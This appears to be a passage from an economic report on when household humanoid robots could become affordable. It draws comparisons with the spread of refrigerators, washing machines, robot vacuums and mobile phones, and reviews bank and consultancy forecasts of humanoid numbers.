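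| Refrigerator, United States, 1939 | 2.1 | 50% |
| Refrigerator, Britain, 1951 | 2.1 | 8% |
| Washing machine, Britain, 1951 | 1.3 | 10% |
| Refrigerator, Britain, 1959 | 1.7–2.6 | 15% |
| Washing machine, Britain, 1959 | 2.1–3.0 | 29% |
| Refrigerator, families in the Mexican programme, 2003 | 1.6 | about 20% |

The British rows use one man's wages, so the ratio for a family with two earners would be lower. The table has no price for Britain in 1967, when half of homes there had a refrigerator.

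At a price of two months' income, ownership was 50% in the United States and 8% in Britain, so no single ratio guarantees a mass market. But none of these appliances reached much more than a tenth of homes while it cost more than about three months' income. Two months' income is about $3,300 for the reference household in the poorest fifth of Americans, which has $20,000 a year, about $480 for the typical household in a lower-middle-income country, and $210 for the household at the extreme poverty line. These amounts are well below what a robot that did two hours of housework a day would be worth to each household, which is $20,600, $1,340 and $410 respectively. If families buy robots the way they bought refrigerators, a shortage of cash will limit sales before the value of the housework does.

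Governments can also change how affordable appliances are. From 1951 to 1958, Britain taxed most household appliances at 50 to 66% of the wholesale price because the Treasury wanted to limit spending and protect the pound. Its credit rules often required a deposit of at least half the price. In 1959, Britain, Australia and Denmark had almost the same income per person, but 15% of homes in England and Wales had a refrigerator, compared with 23% in Denmark and 75% in Australia. Climate must explain some of Australia's lead, but American officials who studied the market at the time attributed Britain's low sales mainly to tax and credit restrictions.

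### Why washing machines often came later

In 1959, washing machines were more common than refrigerators in five of the nine countries for which Scott and Pavlisa give figures for both, including Japan (17% against 3%) and Finland (25% against 14%). They were also more common in Chinese cities in the 1980s. These cases are exceptions to the pattern McNeil and Letschert describe, in which washing machines are consistently rarer than refrigerators even though they may cost less. Where washing machines did lag, the causes are directly relevant to robots, since washing machines and robots both sell mainly by saving work.

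A washing machine needs running water as well as power. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that only 24% of American houses had running water in 1890, and that the average household carried 9,000 gallons a year. With both services, a washing machine saved a lot of time. In a 1945–46 study of 12 farm wives, one woman took four hours to wash a 38-pound load by hand and 41 minutes with electrical equipment. A family that fetches water from a shared tap would lose much of that benefit, because somebody still has to carry the water. A refrigerator needs no water, but it needs power all day.

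People can also wash clothes without owning a machine. In much of the world, they can hire cheap domestic help to do it. In Britain, 43% of households used a laundry service in the late 1940s, and the country had 12,500 launderettes at their peak in the early 1980s. Danish blocks of flats often had a shared laundry, which is probably why only 9% of homes there had their own machine in 1959. Refrigerators are much harder to share. In Britain, they had overtaken washing machines long before 1981, when 96% of homes had a refrigerator.

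Who decides what a household buys also matters. Everybody in a family can enjoy a television, and McNeil and Letschert found that nearly every home with electricity gets one. A washing machine mostly saves time for the woman who does the laundry, and she often had little money of her own. Scott and Pavlisa found that in 1953 an extra £10 in a wife's yearly earnings was associated with a 0.19-point higher chance of owning a washing machine, compared with 0.08 points for an extra £10 in her husband's.

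That could mean that earning money gave wives more say or, as Scott and Pavlisa read it, that wives with jobs had less time for laundry. They also tested the wife's earnings as a share of her husband's, which is closer to a measure of bargaining power, and found no significant effect, though missing answers had shrunk the sample.

A housework robot has the same disadvantages as a washing machine. Hired people can do its work, neighbours could share it or rent it by the hour, and it would mostly save women's time. If it also entertained the children, it might sell faster than it would for housework alone.

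### Shorter delays, lasting gaps

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and sooner for newer technologies. They rarely had a date for first use, so they inferred it from the shape of each country's growth curve. Use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests a recent start. In a 2008 draft, they reported that this method gave precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of the cases.

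The arrival of a technology in a country is a poor guide to how many people there benefit from it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Comin and Mestieri used data on 25 technologies in 139 countries to separate the delay before a technology arrives from how heavily a country uses it in the long run. The delays in poor and rich countries have converged over time, but the gap in use has widened. Passages quoted in *technologies and their diffusion* (2018) give an average delay of 42 years and put use outside Western countries at 47% of the Western level.

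*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies. The average delay was 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Part of that drop comes from the limits of the data, because a technology invented in 2009 can't show a 40-year delay in figures that end in 2023, and countries that haven't adopted it yet aren't counted.

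Fink and colleagues estimate that use in developing economies is 53% of the level in advanced ones, though another of their estimates gives 44%. For cars, it is about a quarter. Mobile networks are the exception, with 4G at 135%, but that figure measures how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

Humanoids are already on sale in many countries within a few years of their launch, so the delay in arrival may be close to zero. The gap in use is the larger concern, because a humanoid in a Nairobi hotel lobby would count as arrival in Kenya but do nothing for a family in a village.

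### Robot vacuum cleaners

Robot vacuums are the closest thing to a household robot with a long sales record. iRobot introduced the Roomba in 2002 at about $200, less than two days' income for a typical American household. If a basic model still costs $200, its price has fallen by about 45% after inflation. The price has never been a serious obstacle for most American families. Relative to income, the Roomba cost about a fortieth as much as a refrigerator did when half of American families had one.

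Few of the world's homes have a robot vacuum. iRobot has sold more than 50 million robots, according to Bondoro's *iRobot*. Even if every one still worked and was in a separate home, they would be in at most 2.5% of the world's more than two billion households. If other makers have sold three robots for each of iRobot's, and half of the total still work, that makes 100 million, enough for less than 5% of households after more than twenty years on the market. Refrigerators reached half of American homes in about that time, but a fairer comparison would use only rich countries, where the share of homes with a robot vacuum is certainly higher.

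Robot vacuums have probably sold slowly because they do so little. They clean open floor, which an ordinary vacuum cleaner or a broom does in a few minutes, and somebody still has to pick up the toys and clean the stairs. Their slow sales show that a low price isn't enough to make a robot sell quickly, but a general-purpose robot would do more and so might sell faster.

Creating the market did not protect iRobot either. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, when it still had 42% of the American market (Liebergall, *Roomba bites the dust*, 2025). Competition had grown, and a planned merger with Amazon had fallen through. Two weeks before the filing, a subsidiary of iRobot's main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, had bought about $191 million of iRobot's debt. iRobot already owed Picea another $161 million (Bloomberg Law, *Carlyle Sells Debt of Roomba Maker as Bankruptcy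 Risks Loom*, 2025). Picea then took over the whole company, and shareholders lost their entire investment.

That kind of competition usually lowers prices for buyers. It also means the firm that sold the robot may not be the one that has to repair it. iRobot said its app and customer service would continue as before. A Roomba can still vacuum a floor without its app, but a humanoid that depends on its maker's servers and remote operators might not be able to do anything without them.

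## Why did phones spread faster?

Phones cost less relative to income than refrigerators did, and poor families could pay for them in small amounts, charge them without a grid connection and share them. Low-income countries went from fewer than one mobile subscription per 100 people in 2000 to 70 in 2025, according to *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) puts ownership in those countries at 53% of people aged ten or over. That was 42 years after the first handheld mobile phone went on sale in the United States for about $4,000. Refrigerators took about twice as long to reach half of the homes in rural China.

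### Subscriptions, owners and users

Subscription counts overstate how many people have a phone, because many people use two SIM cards to get the cheapest calls on each network. If 70% of people in low-income countries are ten or older, the 53% ownership rate in that age group means about 37 owners per 100 people, who hold 70 subscriptions, or nearly two each. In lower-middle-income countries, subscriptions fell from 92.9 per 100 people in 2020 to 90.9 in 2024, according to FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Lower Middle Income Countries*. Some people probably gave up a second SIM card.

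Robots and refrigerators are household goods, so a fair comparison needs the share of households with at least one phone. ITU (2026) estimates that 57% of people aged ten or over in low-income countries own a phone in 2026. If every household had three people in that age group and ownership were random, 92% of households would have a phone (1 − 0.43³). If either everyone in that age group in a household owned a phone or no one did, 57% would. If every household had one or two owners, all would. The true figure is probably between 57% and 92%, since richer families are more likely to own several phones.

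Far fewer people use the internet than own a phone. The table combines ITU's figures for Africa with those of GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, as given in Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* and TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*.

| Africa | Figure | Year and source |
|---|---|---|
| People within reach of mobile broadband | 92% | 2026, GSMA |
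| Subscriptions per 100 people | 92 | 2025, ITU |
| People aged ten or over who own a mobile phone | 66% | 2025, ITU |
| People who use the internet on any device | 36% | 2025, ITU |
| People who use mobile internet on their own device | 28% | 2026, GSMA |
| People who own a smartphone | 24% | 2024, GSMA |

ITU puts most of North Africa in a separate Arab region, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But that can't explain such a large gap between the top and bottom of the table. From 2015 to 2024, mobile broadband reached another 32% of Africans, while the share using it rose by only about 12 percentage points.

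In its September 2026 report, GSMA counted 4.8 billion people worldwide who use mobile internet on their own device and 3.1 billion who live within coverage but don't. About 160 million people came online in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. At the 2025 rate, and with no population growth, it would take 19 years to bring those 3.1 billion people online.

### The price of a handset

The median entry-level smartphone in low- and middle-income countries cost $54 in 2024, up from $50 in 2023, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. In Sub-Saharan Africa it cost about $39. The next table converts these prices into weeks of income for the two poorer reference households, which have about $56 and $24 a week at market exchange rates. The $15 price for a phone that only makes calls and sends texts is an assumption. The subscription figure for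 low-income countries comes from FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Low Income Countries*.

| | Typical household, lower-middle-income country | Household at the extreme poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Basic phone, $15 | 0.3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| Entry-level smartphone, Sub-Saharan Africa, $39 | 0.7 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| Entry-level smartphone, median, $54 | 1.0 week | 2.2 weeks |
| Subscriptions per 100 people in 2024 | 91, lower-middle-income countries | 67, low-income countries |

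A $54 smartphone costs even the poorest household only about half a month's income. No appliance in the American, British and Mexican records was that cheap relative to income when it began to spread. Yet only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet. One reason is that a phone is a personal item, so a household may need several, and three would cost the poorest household almost seven weeks' income.

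According to GSMA, an entry-level handset cost 76% of one person's monthly income for the poorest fifth of people in Sub-Saharan Africa at the end of 2025. GSMA's earlier figure was 87% (Akwagyiram, 2025, *Basic mobile phone costs hold back Africa’s connectivity, report says*), so handsets seem to have become more affordable just before memory prices rose.

GSMA estimated that almost 1.6 billion of the people who live within coverage but don't use mobile internet could afford a $30 smartphone, and 2.2 billion could afford a $20 one. About 900 million would still be offline at $20, some because they can't afford even that and others because they can't read well or don't know how to use the internet. GSMA's members sell airtime and data, so they gain from cheap handsets, and the association campaigns for lower handset taxes. Its head of Africa told TechCabal (2025) that taxes make up 30 to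 40% of the final price in many African countries. If taxes make up 35% of the price of the $54 phone, it would cost $35 without them, or a week and a half's income for the poorest household.

### Paying a little at a time

Mobile operators began selling prepaid credit widely in the 1990s. Before that, a customer usually needed a monthly contract, which shut out people with no credit record or regular wage. Prepaid customers can buy a few cents' worth of calls and stop for a month when money is short.

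Using the network costs more than buying the phone. ITU reports that a monthly data package costs 6.1% of average income per person in the typical least developed country. If that income is $1,000 a year, the data costs about $5 a month, or $183 over three years. A $54 phone is then less than a quarter of the total, and the family can buy the data in small amounts.

Mobile money gave people another reason to own even a basic phone. M-Pesa, which the operator Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007, lets people send money by text message instead of carrying it home or paying a bus driver to deliver it. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty.

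It also made tiny loan payments cheap to collect. M-KOPA, a company founded in Kenya, sells smartphones for a deposit and small daily payments, and locks the phone remotely if the customer stops paying. Such a lender can survive many defaults. Suppose it needs $70 back on a $54 phone to cover interest and collection, and customers who default have paid half on average.

| Customers who default | Total price each customer is charged | Per week for a year |
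|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 ÷ 0.95 = $74 | $1.42 |
| 30% | 70 ÷ 0.85 = $82 | $1.58 |

Tripling the default rate adds 16 cents to the weekly payment. With or without that increase, the payment takes 6 to 7% of the poorest household's income, but the same household would struggle to pay $54 at once.

### Shared phones, used phones and solar chargers

About 710 million people, or 9% of the world's population, get online with somebody else's phone, according to *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge*, an account of GSMA's 2025 report. Because they don't own a device, GSMA counts them among the more than 3.4 billion people who don't use mobile internet. This explains much of the difference between GSMA's total and ITU's count of 2 billion people offline.

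Poor households can also buy used phones. IDC estimated that about 195 million used and refurbished smartphones were sold worldwide in 2023, roughly one for every six new ones. A rich owner who replaces a working phone after three years has already covered most of its cost, so the next buyer pays less. If a $54 phone resells for $25, the poorest household can buy it with about one week's income.

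A family without electricity can charge a phone from a small solar panel. A smartphone battery holds about 15 watt-hours. With five hours of strong sun a day and a quarter of the energy lost before it reaches the battery, a 4-watt panel, smaller than a sheet of paper, can fully charge the phone once a day. Basic phones need less. Phones, unlike refrigerators, could therefore spread to places the electricity grid hadn't reached.

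### The price rise of 2026

AI data centres' demand for memory also made smartphones much more expensive in 2026. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026). Under the new forecast, phones under $200 would fall from 42% of the market to 19%.

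Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up more of their price. GSMA, using Counterpoint Research's data, reports that memory prices more than doubled in the two quarters to early 2026, then rose another 80 to 90% in the second quarter. Memory is therefore at least 3.6 times as expensive as before. If a $54 phone contained $8 of memory, that memory now costs $29, and the extra $21 is almost 40% of the phone's old price. If a $1,000 phone contained $50 of memory, the increase is $130, or 13%.

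Makers have responded by dropping their cheapest models. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reports that 173 million phones under $100 shipped in 2025, and that shipments of these phones fell almost 60% year on year in the second quarter of 2026. In March, GSMA (2026) named six African countries for trials of $40 smartphones, and by September it considered prices of $20 and $30 out of reach.

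IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, which implies a 50% increase from about $455 in 2025. Much of the increase comes from cheap phones disappearing from the market. If phones under $200 average $120 and no individual price changes, the shift in market shares alone would raise the average to about $588, accounting for nearly 60% of the increase. But some of that shift results from price rises, because a phone that goes from $190 to $220 leaves the under-$200 group.

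IDC also expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30%. A 30% rise would increase the price of the $54 phone to $70, or nearly three weeks' income for the poorest household. IDC expects shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but only 4.5% in Western Europe, where more buyers choose expensive phones and pay for them in instalments.

IDC expects the shortage to ease in the second half of 2028. GeekRadar cites a milder forecast from Counterpoint, which expects world shipments to fall 6% in 2027, compared with IDC's 12.6%. It also cites a TrendForce analysis that older types of memory could start getting cheaper sooner than expected.

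Still, phones are about as mature as consumer electronics get, and their cumulative production was growing when prices jumped. Wright's law would have predicted cheaper phones, but it doesn't account for another industry outbidding phone makers for the same parts. Robots use memory too, and the same could happen with any scarce part. If a maker can get only enough good gearboxes for 10,000 robots, it will probably supply factories that pay $30,000 per robot before families that can pay $1,000.

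### What could carry over to robots

Pay-as-you-go credit could work for a robot, since a maker can lock it remotely, but the payments would be far larger. On the terms above, with 10% of customers defaulting, Nori's $1,688 A3 would cost $44 a week for a year, almost 80% of the middle household's income. Spread over three years with no extra interest, it would cost about $15 a week, while two hours of housework a day are worth $9.80 a week. Customers are also likely to stop paying when the machine breaks, and a robot has more parts that can break. If defaults rose from 10% to 30%, each customer's total bill would rise by about $270.

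Sharing or renting looks more promising, but its value depends on how robots wear out. Suppose three middle households share a robot that works 12 hours a day, four for each household. Together they save time worth $1,533 a year and spend $270 a year on electricity and batteries. As before, a robot used by one family lasts five years, and its repairs cost 7.5% of its price each year.

| | Most the three families should pay | Each family's share |
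|---|---|---|
| Robot ages with time, whatever its use | $4,010 | $1,340 |
| Robot wears out three times as fast | $1,460 | $490 |

If wear depends on use, sharing a robot hardly raises its break-even price. Sharing still makes the purchase easier to fund, because a $490 share is about two months' income for the middle household, while buying its own robot at the break-even price would take more than five months' income. The families also have to move the robot between homes. The A3 weighs 20 kg and Unitree's G1 weighs 35 kg, while a phone fits in a pocket.

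Used robots could reach poorer countries as used phones do. A used robot that costs $500 delivered, lasts two more years and needs $150 of repairs a year would cost the middle household $510 a year, including electricity, batteries and interest at 8%. That is almost exactly what saving two hours of housework a day is worth to that household. But a robot's gears, cables and fingers wear with every chore, whereas a phone has hardly any moving parts. Few families in rich countries own a humanoid robot yet, so a large supply of used ones is years away.

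Robots are also harder to repair than phones. Phone repairers work from market stalls and mostly replace screens and batteries, which they can buy for popular models. If each of a robot's 20 joints has a 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 33% (1 − 0.98^20). A local mechanic could replace a failed joint, but only with the right part and access to the maker's software.

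Solar power could run a robot, but the panels would be too big for a windowsill. Under the assumptions used for the phone, a robot that takes 1 kWh a day needs about 270 watts of panels. At an assumed 30 cents a watt, they would cost about $80, more than a third of the $215 that a robot would be worth to the poorest household before shipping and tax. Charging at night would also require a storage battery.

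Phones also become more useful as other people buy them, since each owner can call more people. They were just as useful where wages were low, because sending a messenger to a city 200 km away still meant paying the bus fare and waiting for a reply. A robot that washes dishes doesn't become more useful when the neighbours buy one, and where wages are low it competes with people who will do the job for $0.70 an hour.

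More robots could help each owner indirectly, by giving repairers enough work to open a shop and makers more data to improve their software. But people who buy later also get those benefits, so a poor family has a reason to wait.

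## What do published forecasts say, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts of humanoid sales in 2035 range from about 700,000 to 30 million. Morgan Stanley expects 80 million humanoids in homes in 2050, while Bank of America Institute expects almost 1.9 billion in 2060.

Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) has the lowest figure for 2035, and Roland Berger's optimistic scenario has the highest. Goldman Sachs's forecast is from Du and Isayama's *Humanoid Robot* (2024), and UBS's is from Zhang's *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says* (2025). The table also includes Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) and a forecast by the research firm Berg Insight, reported by I-Connect007.

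| Forecast | Number of humanoids | Price per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis, 2026 | More than 700,000 sold in 2035 | $21,000 |
| Du and Isayama (Goldman Sachs), 2024 | 1.4 million sold in 2035 | $27,000 |
| Roland Berger, 2026 | 10 million sold in 2035, or 30 million in the optimistic scenario | $30,000, or $25,000 |
| I-Connect007 (Berg Insight) | 26 million sold in 2040 | $21,000 |
| Zhang (UBS), 2025 | 2 million in use in 2035, 300 million in 2050 | $16,000–20,000 in 2050 |
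| Citi, 2024 | Almost 650 million in use in 2050 | – |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | About 1 billion in use in 2050, 8% of them in homes | $50,000 in 2050, or as little as $15,000 in lower-income countries |
| Bank of America Institute, 2026 | 10 million sold in 2035, 3 billion in use in 2060, 62% of them in homes | Parts below $17,000 by 2030 |

The prices in the first five rows are the forecast market value divided by the forecast number sold. They will be too high if the market value includes services.

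Some forecasts count one year's sales and others count all the robots in use. Bank of America's forecasts of yearly sales add up to about 29 million robots by 2035. If sales in Goldman's forecast grow steadily from 2027 and each robot lasts five years, as its analysts assume, about 4 million would be in use by then. Morgan Stanley expects 13 million, according to *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025). The four banks' forecasts of robots in use in 2035 range from 2 million to 29 million.

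Citi's separate forecast of 4 billion robots by 2050 isn't comparable with any of these because it covers AI robots of every kind, including ones that clean, drive and make deliveries.

### Morgan Stanley's billion

Morgan Stanley forecasts a billion humanoids, of which about 930 million would do simple, repetitive work, mostly in industry and commerce. The bank thinks a robot able to do many household jobs is about a decade away, and that prices will then have to fall a long way before many families buy one.

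Its price for rich countries falls slowly, from $200,000 in 2024 to $150,000 in 2028 and $50,000 in 2050. Cumulative production would have to double 16.6 times, growing at least 100,000-fold, to put a billion robots in use. If the price fell to a quarter of its starting level over those doublings, the learning rate would be about 8%. The learning rate for Unitree's production costs, calculated from its accounts, was 7%.

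Morgan Stanley's starting price is odd, since even its price for 2050 is higher than the average humanoid's price in the first half of 2026, which was just under $30,000. The bank may have in mind a much more capable robot than the ones on sale. If so, its forecast is for a product whose price nobody can track today.

Morgan Stanley expects 10% of American households, or 15 million, to own a humanoid if the price is $50,000. Ownership would be 3% among households earning $50,000 to $75,000 a year and 33% among those earning more than $200,000. The robot would cost the first group 8 to 12 months' income and the second less than three months'. This pattern fits the history of refrigerators and washing machines, which rarely spread far beyond a tenth of homes while they cost more than about three months' income. The reference household in the poorest fifth of Americans would need two and a half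 years' income to buy the robot.

The bank's figures for China don't fit together. It expects 3% of Chinese households to own a humanoid, or about 4 million robots, but China has almost 500 million households, and 3% of them would be about 15 million. Whichever figure is right, China and the United States would have 19 to 30 million of the 80 million household robots. All other countries would share the remaining 50 to 61 million, at most about one robot for every 25 homes. Many of these robots would presumably be in Europe and Japan. Even at the lower price of $15,000, a humanoid would cost the typical household in a lower-middle-income country more than five years of its present income.

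*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) reproduces an earlier Morgan Stanley forecast of the number of humanoid robots in the United States at two-year intervals.

| Year | Humanoids in use in the United States | Share of the 2050 total |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40,000 | 0.1% |
| 2036 | 1.4 million | 2% |
| 2040 | 8.4 million | 13% |
| 2044 | 26.7 million | 43% |
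| 2050 | 62.7 million | 100% |

More than half of the robots in this forecast arrive after 2044, so sales could match it for ten years and still end up far above or below it.

The bank later raised its 2050 forecast for the United States by exactly 15 million robots, to 77.7 million. It now expects 15 million robots in American homes, so the earlier forecast probably covered only robots at work. In May 2026 it also raised its estimate of the world market in 2050 from $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Its forecast of China's share of the robots stayed at 30%.

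### Will ordinary families buy them?

Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoid robots in 2060, about 1.1 billion of them outside homes. Morgan Stanley forecasts a similar number outside homes, 930 million, in 2050. Household robots account for about 90% of the difference between the two totals. Morgan Stanley's number of household robots would have to grow 23-fold between 2050 and 2060 to match Bank of America's.

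Bank of America's forecast, explained in its institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025), assumes that humanoids will replace 20% of industrial workers and 50% of service workers, with each robot doing the work of 2.5 people in industry or 1.5 in services. It also assumes that the world will eventually have about 0.7 humanoids per household.

That edition put only 32% of the robots in homes and 65% in services, which was probably a mistake. If 1.95 billion service robots each replaced 1.5 people, they would replace 2.9 billion workers. That would be half of all service workers only if there were almost 6 billion service workers, far more than today's global labour force. Swapping the two shares would put 65% of the robots in homes, close to the 62% in the 2026 edition.

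For the world to average 0.7 robots per household, either many homes in poorer countries must have one or many rich families must own several. If high-income and upper-middle-income countries have 60% of the world's households, and each of those homes had one robot, a quarter of homes in poorer countries would still need one. The bank gives no household price for this forecast, but if parts cost $13,000, its lowest figure for 2030 to 2035, a 35% gross margin would put the price at $20,000 or more. That is almost seven years of the middle household's present income.

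Macquarie's *Are we turning a corner on the humanoid robot age*, from about 2022, similarly forecast that demand from homes would make humanoids a $3 trillion market by 2050. Morgan Stanley expects a larger market with very few household sales, so a forecast of trillions of dollars is a poor guide to how many families will own a robot.

### How much work will they do?

Differences in price explain little of the disagreement. Most of the forecasts imply $16,000 to $30,000 per robot, but their sales figures for 2035 differ by a factor of 40. Morgan Stanley's price is the highest, yet it expects three times as many robots in 2050 as UBS does, so it must expect them to be useful in many more jobs.

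Bank of America's ratio for services is 1.5 workers replaced per robot. At that ratio, Morgan Stanley's 930 million working robots would replace 1.4 billion workers, well over a third of today's labour force. UBS's 300 million would replace at most 450 million, or about an eighth.

Goldman's analysts compared the cost of a robot with the value of its work and concluded that consumer use could pay for itself from 2028 to 2031. They assumed that a robot would be twice as productive as a human worker. A factory robot might manage that by working at night, but a family has a limited amount of housework. Humanoids in Chinese factories are about half as productive as people, according to the assessment that MERICS cites. That is a quarter of the productivity Goldman assumed, so a robot expected to pay for itself in two years would take eight, longer than the five years the analysts expect it to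 last.

Du and Isayama themselves wrote that it was an open question whether a general-purpose robot could handle household jobs such as care of the elderly. Two years later, Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) named the shortage of training data as the main obstacle and found that AI models still fell short of people on simple tasks, such as finding an object and working out how to handle it. The bank nevertheless seems to have kept its forecast. It expects Korean companies to make, or supply parts for, 412,000 humanoids in 2035, which it calls 30% of world production. That implies a total of about 1.4 million, the same as in its January 2024 forecast.

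Roboticists tend to expect slower progress in homes. Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, expects a consumer robot that does "one thing extremely well" in eight to ten years, according to UBS's *Greater China Conference 2026* (2026). Her forecast is for about 2035 and does not cover general-purpose robots.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba, disputes the robots' humanoid shape as well as the forecast timing. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* that Brooks called Elon Musk's vision of household robots "pure fantasy thinking" and predicted that successful robots would have wheels and not look human. Brooks has a stake too, as a founder of a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. If he is right about wheels, humanoid forecasts could be badly wrong even if families do get useful robots.

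Analysts at the same banks also disagree with one another. Citi's *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) finds that intelligent robot arms are the best choice in more than 90% of manufacturing cases, and that keeping a two-legged robot balanced uses a lot of battery power. In a note on specialised robots, UBS says humanoids that can do all the household chores are "still a long way" off. UBS's estimate of 300 million humanoids by 2050 doesn't depend on such robots if most of the 300 million work outside homes.

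### When could robots outnumber people?

Zaccone and colleagues treat humanoids as a population, like people or bacteria. Their equation for its growth is:

robots added per year = (q + r × a) × e^(K × a^γ)

Here a is the number of humanoids in use, in billions. The first term, q, is the roughly 10,500 robots that factories would add each year even if none were in use. The second, r, is 0.65, so while robots are rare, the existing stock also supports growth of 65% a year. K is −1.89, which makes the last part of the equation shrink as robots become common. γ is 0.59, which spreads that slowdown over the whole period. At a billion robots, growth falls to about 10% a year.

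The researchers chose these values so that the curve would start at 10,000 robots in 2025, a rough estimate by the demographer Joseph Chamie, and reach a billion in 2050, as Morgan Stanley forecasts. For the years between, they scaled the bank's American curve up to a billion. Since 0.06% of the American total is in place by 2030, they put 0.06% of the billion, or about 640,000 robots, in the world that year.

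The equation fits those points with a typical error of about 3%, while a standard S-curve forced through the same start and end is typically off by a factor of 1.6. But the points come from one bank's scenario, so the good fit shows only that the equation can reproduce that scenario, as Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge. The equation also gives 13.1 million robots in 2035, almost exactly Morgan Stanley's own world figure, but that match isn't independent evidence either.

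If growth continues on the same curve after 2050, there will be almost 4 billion humanoids in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. Humanoids will outnumber people this century only if growth speeds up, for example because robots help to build more robots. The researchers tested what would happen if this effect added a further 4% a year from 2050, with the rate falling, staying steady or rising as robots became more common.

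| Assumption | Humanoids outnumber people |
|---|---|
| The curve continues unchanged | Not by 2100 |
| Robots add 4% a year from 2050, with a falling rate | About 2100 |
| The same, with a steady rate | About 2090 |
| The same, with a rising rate | About 2083 |
| The number in use grows 73.5% every year from 2025 | 2050 |

This kind of growth can sustain itself only if robots build new ones faster than the old ones wear out. If a robot lasts ten years, about ten in every hundred wear out each year, so every hundred robots must help build more than ten new ones a year. For robots to outnumber people by 2100, every hundred would have to help build about 13 a year, assuming that ordinary factories kept adding robots as before.

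Zaccone and colleagues also tried 4,096 combinations of assumptions. Across these, every hundred robots would have to build between about 10 and 34 more a year. The figure depended mainly on how long robots last, when they start building each other and whether they become more productive as their numbers grow. The number of robots in 2025 mattered much less, so better shipment counts would hardly narrow the range.

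The equation has no term for price, income or the kind of work robots do, so a total of 4 billion humanoids could mean one in almost every home, or nearly all of them in factories and warehouses.

### The record so far

Forecasters have predicted the number of robots sold fairly well, but they have predicted who would buy them badly. The best test is Goldman's forecast of 20,000 shipments in 2025, reported in Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs* (2024), because the bank made it in March 2024, when it expected only 3,500 shipments for 2024. Bank of America and UBS made their 2025 forecasts during 2025, and UBS's appears in *UBS examines opportunities from humanoid robots for the tech sector* (2025).

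Longport reports UBS's forecast for 2026, and Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026) reports Goldman's. The outcomes below are the research firms' shipment counts.

| Forecast | Year forecast | Humanoids | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, March 2024 | 2025 | 20,000 | 13,000–18,000 |
| Bank of America, April 2025 | 2025 | 18,000 | 13,000–18,000 |
| UBS, June 2025 | 2025 | 15,000 | 13,000–18,000 |
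| UBS, early 2026 | 2026 | 30,000 | More than 38,000 by September |
| Goldman Sachs, February 2026 | 2026 | 51,000 | More than 38,000 by September |
| Bank of America, March 2026 | 2026 | 90,000 | More than 38,000 by September |

Goldman's 2024 forecast was too high by between 11% and 54%, which is good for a market that grew several-fold in a year. The bank's analysts thought the forecast was closer than that. After visiting suppliers, they estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 humanoids had shipped in 2025, according to Awesome Capital (2026). By September 2026, shipments had passed UBS's forecast for the year. Berg Insight forecast 16,000 for the year, but more than that shipped in the third quarter alone. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 would require about 52,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third, though the higher counts from Chinese industry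 bodies would put it within reach.

Goldman's number was roughly right, but it was wrong about where the demand would come from. It expected car factories and dangerous jobs to need the robots, but most went to laboratories, stages and sites where robots record training data. Counterpoint projected that logistics, car-making and other manufacturing would take 72% of humanoids in 2027, a figure that Bank of America Institute used in its March 2026 report. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturing and logistics took only 18% in the first half of 2026. Forecasts in which humanoids spread from factories to homes depend on factories buying them first.

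Goldman Sachs first expected humanoids to make economic sense in factories between 2025 and 2028 and for consumers between 2030 and 2035. In 2024 it moved the factory dates one year earlier and the consumer dates two to four years earlier. Factories are still buying so few humanoids that the original dates now look more realistic.

All of these forecasters have something to sell. Banks earn fees when robot makers list their shares or raise money. Consultancies such as Roland Berger and Bain & Company, which published *Humanoid robots at work*, sell advice to companies deciding whether to invest. Goldman warns in its report that it does business with the companies it covers. In the year before the report, it provided investment banking services to 62% of the companies whose shares it rated "buy" and 44% of those it rated "sell". These figures cover every industry, and the gap doesn't prove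 bias, since successful companies also raise more money.

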